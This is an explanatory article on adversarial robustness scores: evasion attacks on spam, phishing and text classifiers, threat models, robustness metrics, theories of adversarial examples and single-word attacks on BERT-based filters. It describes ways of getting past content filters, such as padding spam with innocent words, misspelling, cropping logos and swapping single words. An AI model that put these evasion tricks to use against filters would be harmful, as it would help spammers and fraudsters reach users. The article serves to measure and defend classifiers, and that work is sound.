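# Adversarial robustness scores: measuring how easily small input changes fool a classifier

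## Evasion attacks and what a robustness score measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, photographs by the object they show, or chatbot requests into permitted and forbidden. Machine-learning classifiers learn the sorting rule from labelled examples, and developers usually judge them by the share of new examples they label correctly. That share is a poor guide when people try to fool the classifier, as spammers and fraudsters do, because a slight change to the input is often enough to succeed. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label despite such changes, and a robustness score measures that ability. Many of the scoring methods come from research on images, but content filters, the classifiers that decide whether a text may pass, need robustness scores too.

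### From score to label

Most classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a label. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the score of an input x as g(x), and label x malicious if g(x) is zero or more and legitimate otherwise. The decision threshold here is zero, and an input's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. Operators can move the threshold. In a spam filter, a stricter setting blocks more spam but also more ordinary mail. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that companies tune their phishing detectors to keep false alarms rare, and so let a significant number of phishing pages through.

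A toy spam filter shows how an attacker can use this arrangement. Suppose the filter starts every message at −2, adds 2 points for "winner" and 1.5 for "prize", and subtracts 1 point each for "meeting" and "invoice". A message with the first two words scores 1.5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds a closing line that mentions a meeting and an invoice, the score drops to −0.5 and the message goes through, though a human reader still sees an offer of a prize.

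An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes a classifier to give a wrong label. The change is called a perturbation. The altered input is called an adversarial example if it fools the classifier although its true label has not changed, as when an altered spam message gets past a filter but is still spam. In images, the perturbation can be too small to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels correctly and a second version that people can't distinguish from the first but the network labels incorrectly.

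An attacker who only just crosses the threshold has a fragile success, since the operator can undo it with a small adjustment. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume a more ambitious attacker, who looks for the altered input with the lowest possible score within a fixed distance of the original:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original input, d measures how far the altered version has moved from it, and d_max is the limit on that distance. The attacker's budget includes this limit and the number of queries the attacker may send to the classifier. How distance is measured depends on the application. For spam, d could be the number of words changed, and d_max the number the spammer can change before the message loses its point. Some domains add other constraints. For example, someone hiding malicious code in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.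 A threat model is a full statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and a robustness score has no definite meaning without one.

### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on learning systems first by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker controls some of the training data or its labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, when the model is finished and the attacker can only choose its inputs. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to inputs they want the model to get wrong.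 Measuring resistance to evasion therefore doesn't show whether somebody tampered with the training set.

The same taxonomy also sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see the output, either a full score or only the final label. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training set. The second attack scenario that Biggio and colleagues consider is gray-box. The attacker knows the type of classifier and how it represents its inputs, gathers similar data, trains a substitute model, and attacks the substitute, hoping that whatever fools it will also fool the real classifier.

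White-box attackers are rare outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because these attacks need only the interface that ordinary users have.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. It quotes one paper that calls its attacker "white-box" although the attacker has no access to the training data, and another that calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". One "black-box" attacker in the reviewed papers starts with ready-made models for the same task as the target. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore has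 to read the threat models in full.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Evasion attacks are older than the current generation of AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that they exist for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, like the toy filter above. By then, spammers were disguising typical spam words and padding their messages with innocent ones. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues also mentions a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li as an early case of evasion, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists it among the earliest work on poisoning, so 2004 is the safer starting point.

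In 2013, two groups independently extended work on evasion to more kinds of classifiers. Biggio and colleagues noted that earlier work covered only linear classifiers and a related family. Their method works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the score fastest, then moves the input that way. They tested it on handwritten digits and then on detectors of malicious PDF files, which were easy to evade.

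The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, worked on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they showed that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". They also found that images made to fool one network were often hard for other networks to classify, even those trained on different examples. This makes the stand-in attack practical, so keeping a model secret offers only partial protection.

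Small input changes can also fool linear classifiers, as people who had worked on spam filters already knew. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points this out to dispute many readers' view that these results showed a flaw peculiar to deep neural networks.

### Four measures from one test

Suppose a tester has 100 spam messages and a filter that catches 90 of them. The tester then plays the spammer and alters each of the 90, within an agreed budget, to get it past the filter. This works for 36. The filter still catches the other 54. (The 10 messages that it missed from the start need no altering, and they remain misses.)

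Detection under attack is the share of harmful inputs that the filter still catches after the attack, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct decisions that the attack overturns, here 36 out of 90, or 40%. People easily confuse the two because both depend on the same 36 messages, but the denominators differ.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after the attack. Both cover all the inputs in a test, including harmless ones. Suppose the example also includes 100 ordinary emails, of which the filter passes 95 and wrongly blocks 5. The spammer has no reason to alter the ordinary emails. Clean accuracy is then 185 out of 200, and robust accuracy is 149 out of 200.

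| Measure | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct labels before the attack, by all inputs | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| Robust accuracy | Correct labels after the attack, by all inputs | 149 of 200 (74.5%) |
| Detection under attack | Harmful inputs still caught, by all harmful inputs | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| Attack success rate | Inputs flipped, by inputs handled correctly at first | 36 of 90 (40%) |

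Detection under attack is usually the most useful figure for someone running a filter. Robust accuracy is higher in the table only because half of the test messages were not attacked, and it would be higher still if the test included more ordinary mail. The attack success rate can also mislead. A poor filter that catches 50 of the 100 messages and loses 10 of those to the attack has an attack success rate of 20%, half that of the first filter, but it stops only 40 messages under attack, while the first filter stops 54.

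### Why the measured score is at best an upper bound

All of these figures depend on how good the attack was. A filter is robust on a given message only if no change within the budget can flip the label, and no tester can try every change. In a 200-word message with ten possible substitutes for each word, there are about 250 trillion ways to replace exactly five words. An attack uses a search method to try a tiny fraction of them. Finding a version that gets through proves that the filter fails on that message, but if the attack finds none, one may still exist.

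The robust accuracy a test reports is at best an upper bound on the true value, because the test counts only the failures its attack finds. In the spam example, the true detection rate under attack for those 100 messages is 54% or lower. A better attack might get 50 of the 90 messages through instead of 36, which would lower the figure to 40% without any change to the filter. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, since anyone can inspect the messages that got through, but a high score depends partly on the tester's failure to find more of them.

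The qualifier "at best" is needed because even the bound can be wrong. If the tester counts a message as a successful attack although the changes turned it into gibberish, the filter scores worse than it should. The 100 messages are also a small sample of all spam, so the score can be too high or too low by chance.

Researchers keep finding stronger attacks. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir tested a new way of choosing which wrong label to aim for, on image classifiers that other researchers had hardened. The strongest attack available until then was AutoAttack. The new attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had, and on some more, in a fifth of the time. Scores based on AutoAttack alone were therefore slightly too high for those classifiers. Other corrections have been much larger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly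 published defences that looked good against weak attacks and then broke under stronger ones. They therefore want new defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether attackers outside the laboratory use methods like these. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by gradient-based adversarial examples. They then studied data from a cybersecurity company's commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login and payment pages that fraudsters use to steal passwords and card numbers.

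According to Draganovic and colleagues, a detector of this type compares the look of a web page with the genuine pages of well-known brands and computes its confidence that the page imitates one of them. It flags the page as phishing if the confidence is high, lets it pass if the confidence is low, and sends it to a queue for human analysts if the confidence is in between. An attacker can gain by lowering the confidence only to the middle range, because a page in the queue escapes the automatic block.

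Vassilev and colleagues write that the study identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the company's detector marked as uncertain. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues put the uncertain cases at about 9,000 for July 2022 alone and explain that most were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at only a small subset of the rest, so 100 in 4,600 should not be read as a rate. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the tally of tricks that got the 100 pages past the detector, including altered styling of the company name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23), cropping (20), leaving out the company name (16) and masking part of the page (3). The full tally comes to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Attackers can use these tricks without computing a gradient or knowing much about machine learning.

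The tally involves some guesswork, because two researchers inferred each tactic from the look of the page and only the fraudsters could confirm it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Still, the pattern fits attacks seen on other systems. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as people wearing masks, using deepfakes, or holding up pictures and videos of somebody else.

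The time and effort an attack takes are a plausible reason. Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A fraudster who is paid by results might well prefer the third-place method, although a score that counts queries would rank it as the weaker attack.

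This affects how a tester chooses attacks. A phishing detector could score very well against invisible pixel changes and still miss a page with a cropped logo, because cropping exceeds a budget set for small changes. The upper bound from such a test holds only for changes within that budget, and the fraudsters in this study were not limited to those changes.

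## Why small changes flip a classifier's decision

Cropping a logo changes it visibly, so it is easy to see how this could mislead a detector that compares logos. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues made to photographs in 2013 are harder to explain because people can't see them. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of the space of possible images, where ordinary photographs almost never fall. Later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples fill dense regions of that space. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations but still disagree about how much each one accounts for.

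### How small changes add up

The simplest explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may raise or lower every feature by at most ε. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises each feature that has a positive weight and lowers each feature that has a negative one. Feature i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total shift is

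ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of features and m is their average absolute weight. With 1,000 features, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, each feature contributes only about 0.001, but together they move the score by 1.0. The attacker can lower the score by the same amount by reversing every change. Any input with a margin below 1.0 is therefore open to attack.

Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its changes go in random directions, so most of their contributions cancel out. In this example, the typical shift would be about 0.03, assuming all the weights are equal in size. A classifier can therefore classify grainy photographs accurately and still fail under attack.

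More features make the attack stronger only if the weights don't shrink to compensate. A model with ten times as many features and weights a tenth of the size would be no easier to fool.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of the original images wrong, and 99% wrong after an attack that could change each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered by that much. For neural networks, the paper used the gradient in place of the weights, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increased the network's error. One such step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits. Because a single straight step worked so well, the paper concluded that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective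 on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and behave exactly like a linear classifier within each one. If the linear explanation held, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The path between them instead crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. The derivation is exact for linear classifiers, but this result is a serious objection to the explanation as a full account of neural networks. Small contributions could still add up across regions if the weights change little from one region to the next.

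### Patterns that people don't use

The linear explanation doesn't account for why a network gives weight to so many faint details. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that those details are good evidence of the label. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each input x. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that its values tend to correlate with the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

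To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a class at random and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a photograph that still looked exactly like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat".

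A new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently matched the wrong label. The network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

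In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network relies on, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network withstood attacks much better than one trained on the original images.

These experiments show that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, but they don't rule out others. Ilyas and colleagues point to work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and proposes a way to distinguish them from examples that do exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful features at all, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images.

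### The geometry of many dimensions

Another group of explanations starts from the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. In a cube with 1,000 dimensions, only about two billionths of the volume lies more than 1% of the side length away from every face, so almost every point is close to a face. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have used related facts to prove that, if the data are spread out widely enough and a classifier makes some mistakes, most inputs will be close to one that it gets wrong.

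Real photographs cluster tightly within each class instead of spreading out in that way. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) acknowledges this but still finds that the number of dimensions matters, based on comparing versions of the same image collections at different resolutions. In a collection of vegetable and seed images, the average squared change needed to fool the classifier fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, and the typical change per pixel fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. In a collection of food images, the squared change fell by a factor of between five and six.

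Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated that, for an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

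Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, about 250 for the most robust networks. This correlation fits the theory, but the sampling method may contribute to it. Each sample begins as noise, which varies in every direction. A fragile network reaches high confidence after a slight change, so its samples may still be mostly noise when the search stops. The high dimension could then be partly a result of fragility as well as a cause.

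### How networks pack features together

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store information. A network represents a concept such as fur or wheels as a direction among its internal activations. It can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement researchers call superposition. The overlaps rarely matter for ordinary inputs, which involve only a few concepts at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.1. Each adds 0.01 to the network's "cat" signal, for a total of 1.0. The linear explanation involves the same sum, but over pixels instead of internal features.

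Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They could control how tightly each network packed its features, and tighter packing generally made the network easier to attack. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, loosened the packing. They found signs of the same effect in a real image classifier, but they could only measure its packing indirectly and could not change it.

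*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts the most effective perturbation for a small network from how its features overlap. A standard gradient-based attack found almost the same perturbation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. When the network had enough room to give each class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The overlaps also explained why attacks carry over between networks. 98% of attacks carried over when the networks' features were arranged in nearly the same way, but only 5% did when the arrangements differed.

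The match was looser in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the final decision to force more overlap, then compared each attack's side effects on the other classes with the effects the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other things can too.

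Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, which suggests that superposition isn't the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. On simple two-class tasks, adversarially trained networks represented up to twice as many features as before. On ten-class tasks the number sometimes fell, by as much as 60%, and wider networks were more likely to add features than narrow ones. Task difficulty may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction, since their real classifier had to learn a much harder task, but the two teams also measured superposition differently.

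Researchers disagree mainly about where the weakness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, in which some predictive patterns are brittle and any accurate network will tend to learn them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network stores it. The best-known evidence fits both explanations. Attacks may carry over between networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same brittle patterns, or because they arrange their features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the experiment with the wrong labels, arguing that the perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that a new network can learn from.

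### Why text is different

All of these experiments used images or artificial data, where an attacker can change every number slightly. Text doesn't allow that. An attacker can change the word "prize" or leave it alone, but can't change it by 1%. Neural text classifiers turn each word into a list of numbers, and changing the word replaces the whole list. A text attack therefore usually makes a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones.

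An attacker can cause such a jump by misspelling a word. Most modern text classifiers first divide the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A word like "winner" may be a single token, but a misspelled version can break into several fragments. A human reader barely notices the error, but the classifier receives a different sequence of tokens, which may rarely have appeared in the spam it was trained on.

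Classifiers also learn surface cues, which are words that tend to occur with a label without being the reason for it. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that a classifier repeatedly mistook business news for technology news when they inserted the word "online". The word presumably appeared more often in the technology articles the classifier was trained on. An attacker can add or remove such a cue without changing the substance of the text.

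Classifiers are also weak on rare phrasings. Spammers can offer a prize in countless ways, but any collection of spam contains many examples of the popular ones and few or none of the rest. The classifier has to label a rare phrasing based on whatever it has in common with the training text, and that label can easily be wrong.

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score 1.2 above the decision threshold. The spammer replaces "prize" with "reward", which lowers the score by 0.8, and "claim" with "collect", which lowers it by another 0.6. Neither change would have been enough alone, but together they put the message 0.2 below the threshold, so it gets through even though it makes the same offer. (It is often harder to judge whether a replacement preserves the meaning.) If these were the two best replacements available, the filter would be robust on this message against a one-word budget but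 not a two-word budget.

The effects of two replacements add up in a linear filter, but in a neural network the effect of the second can depend on the first, so a tester has to try them together.

### What a single word can do

Changing one word is often enough to flip a classifier's decision. Xu and colleagues examined three existing attacks that could change as many words as needed, and counted how many successful attempts changed only one. For the most successful attack, 38.6% of successful attempts on news articles and 66.2% on movie reviews changed a single word.

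This led the researchers to define two measures. The first, κ (kappa), describes a single word in the classifier's vocabulary. The researchers take the sentences that the classifier labels correctly and, in each one, replace each word in turn with the chosen word. A sentence counts as flipped if at least one replacement changes its label. The word's κ is the share of these sentences that it flips.

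The second measure, ρ (rho), describes the whole classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a sentence and a word in which the word cannot flip the sentence, which works out as

ρ = 1 − average κ

If a vocabulary had only four words, with κ values of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the average would be 20% and ρ would be 80%.

Xu and colleagues calculated exact values for classifiers based on BERT, a language model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 hours for the movie review classifier. They therefore also developed a faster method, which uses gradients to estimate which replacements are most likely to flip the decision, tries those first and stops after a long run of failures. This method misses some flips, so its estimate of ρ is an upper bound.

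The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could flip the classifier's decision on as many as 38.7% of the news articles and 49.4% of the reviews. But about 95% of the vocabulary could flip the decision on at least 6.5% of the news articles and 12.4% of the reviews.

However, MIT's article about the study, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), says that 0.1% of the words could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The study's figures rule this out if "all reversals" means every flip that a single word can cause. The review classifier had a ρ of 83.8%, so the average word flipped 16.2% of the sentences. Even if each of the top 30 words had flipped every sentence, they would have caused less than 1% of all flips.

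A classifier with a high ρ can still be easy to fool. The news classifier had a ρ of 90.9%, but an attack that Xu and colleagues designed around the 50 words with the highest κ succeeded against it 82.7% of the time. On the reviews, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time. This happens because ρ averages over the whole vocabulary, while an attacker needs only one word that works. If 300 of the 30,000 words can flip a sentence, it counts as 99% robust towards ρ, even though any of the 300 is enough for an attack.

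Another difference is that κ and ρ do not account for meaning or fluency. Adding "terrible" to a favourable review may change its meaning, in which case the new label is correct. The attack filters out many such cases by requiring the new sentence to be similar to the old one. Human raters judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news articles and 93% of the altered reviews. The attack needs the classifier's gradients to choose its words, so Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider might calculate the list and leak it.

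They then retrained the classifiers using single-word changes, a method they call SP-Defense. For half of the examples in each training step, they replaced one word with the substitute that looked most damaging according to the gradient, and kept the correct label. The other half mixed original sentences, sentences with a random replacement, and sentences with a word typical of another class. They compared SP-Defense with retraining on random replacements only and with A2T, an existing adversarial training method. DistilBERT in the table is a smaller version of BERT.

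| Attack success rate of the single-word attack | No retraining | Random words | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT, movie reviews | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, sentiment | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| DistilBERT, news topics | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| DistilBERT, movie reviews | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
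| DistilBERT, sentiment | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |

The MIT article highlights the first row, reporting that 66% of attacks succeeded with competing methods and 33.7% with the new one. The 66% is the result for random words. With A2T, the better competitor, 62.7% of attacks succeeded, so the improvement is still large. Clean accuracy did not fall on the news articles, and it fell by at most 1.3 percentage points elsewhere. Retraining also made the three older attacks less successful in 20 of 24 tests, even though those attacks can change several words.

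However, the gains varied a lot. With BERT on the sentiment data, SP-Defense beat A2T by less than one point. With DistilBERT on the movie reviews, SP-Defense didn't help, and the two alternatives left the classifier much easier to fool than before.

The movie reviews also show that measuring robustness on training data can make a defense look more effective than it is. After SP-Defense, the BERT classifier's estimated ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on sentences from the training set, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on sentences it had not seen in training. On those unseen sentences, the single-word attack still succeeded 61.8% of the time.

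## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The success rate of the single-word attack depended on its rules as well as on the classifier. If Xu and colleagues had allowed two words to be changed or accepted less similar sentences, the rate would probably have been higher. A tester therefore has to set the rules before running an attack and publish them with the score.

### What to settle in advance

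The tester first chooses which inputs to alter. To measure how much spam a filter catches under attack, the tester should use spam messages of the kind the filter really receives, including some it already misses. Most researchers give the attacker a random input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) credits earlier work on spam with distinguishing a spammer who must get one particular message through from one who is content to get any message through. The second spammer has an easier job and can start from whichever message is closest to the filter's threshold, so a test on random messages will underestimate the danger.

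The tester also decides how much the attacker knows, from full access to the model down to its outputs alone, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In most tests, the filter stays fixed while the attacker adapts to it. In practice, spammers and filter operators respond to each other repeatedly. If spammers keep using one method that doesn't depend on the current filter, the operator can collect their messages and train a new filter on them.

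The tester then limits the attack by stating which parts of the input may change (perhaps the wording of an email but not the link it contains), how much they may change, and how many queries the attacker may send. A spammer with an account at the same mail provider can try hundreds of versions, unless the provider suspends the account after five blocked messages.

Finally, the tester has to specify which wrong outcome counts. For a spam filter, it is usually a missed spam message. With more than two labels, an attack can be targeted, meaning it must produce one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts. For example, a targeted attack on a news classifier might have to get a business story labeled as sport. A targeted attack can never succeed more often than the best untargeted attack within the same limits.

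Some attackers want false alarms instead. If they flood a filter with harmless messages worded to get blocked, the operator may loosen the threshold or switch the filter off. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an attack on a system's integrity and treat attacks on availability separately, but a flood of false alarms can damage both. A test for this must start with harmless inputs, which detection under attack leaves out.

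### Measuring change in images

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so the perturbation is a list of differences between the altered image and the original. Researchers usually limit its size with one of three norms:

- L0 is the number of entries that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

Suppose an image has only three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes these values by 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Two pixels changed, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is the largest change, 0.4. The table compares this perturbation with two others.

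| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last perturbation is the smallest by L0 and the largest by the other two norms, so a classifier's score can depend on which norm the tester picks.

Each norm is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. L0 ignores the size of the changes, so a few glaring white pixels count as a small perturbation and a faint brightening of the whole picture counts as a huge one. L∞ ignores how many pixels change, so a limit of 0.25 allows visible noise on every pixel but rules out a single bright dot. L2 depends on both the number and the size of the changes, but not on where they fall. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that are all the same L2 distance from a reference photograph, although some look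 far more different from it than others.

People would hardly notice if an image moved sideways by one pixel, but the change can be large under all of these norms because dark pixels may replace bright ones. For example, moving a white dot one place in a row of three pixels turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), which gives an L2 distance of 1.41 and an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum.

### Measuring change in text

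The simplest measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It is useful for limiting misspellings, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning. In the sentence "You can now claim your prize," replacing "now" with "not" withdraws the offer with an edit distance of only 1, while replacing "prize" with "reward" keeps the offer but has an edit distance of 6.

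Testers can also limit the share of words changed. Both of these replacements change one word in six, or about 17%, so this measure doesn't distinguish between them. A percentage limit also allows more changes in longer texts. A 10% limit allows two changed words in a 20-word review and 20 in a 200-word email.

To get closer to meaning, many attacks compare sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the attack calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

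similarity = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is its L2 norm. For the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the numerator is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. Identical lists score 1. The attack rejects any altered sentence whose similarity to the original is below a chosen minimum.

The weak point of the similarity check is the embedding model, which also makes mistakes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report that similarity scores from one widely used model correlated with human ratings at 0.78 on a standard test, and scores from a BERT-based model at 0.87. An attack that tries thousands of replacements may also find a sentence that fools both the classifier and the similarity check. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) observes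 that earlier studies had not considered adversarial examples that arise from the checks.

Testers use these measures anyway because, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, asking people to judge every altered text is slow and expensive.

### When the true label changes

If a spammer deletes the offer from a message and the filter lets the rest through, the filter has made no mistake, because the message is no longer spam. Researchers call an altered text valid if it keeps its true label, and an adversarial example must be valid.

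Automated attacks produce many invalid texts. In an example from Morris and colleagues, an attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as a human reader might. Edits that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its correct label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespearean English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label.

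Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured how common invalid texts are. They ran nine attacks that replace or insert words on classifiers of film and service reviews, then asked 378 people whether each text was positive or negative. The participants labelled 72% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 89% of the originals, so the alterations account for a gap of about 17 percentage points. The paper overstates the damage by treating all 28% of the altered texts that participants got wrong as cases in which the attack changed how people understood the text.

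People labelled the texts altered by four of the attacks about as accurately as the originals. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, they were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those texts may now belong to the other class, and others may have become too muddled to judge.

In the spam example from the start, detection under attack was 54% because 36 altered messages got past the filter. If human readers decide that 9 of the 36 no longer make the offer, 27 real failures remain and detection rises to 63%. But that figure may be too high, because the attack stopped searching on each of those 9 messages once it fooled the filter, and it might have found valid versions of some of them if it had continued. It is better to check validity during the search, so that the attack rejects invalid versions and keeps looking.

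### Success rates after human judges set the limits

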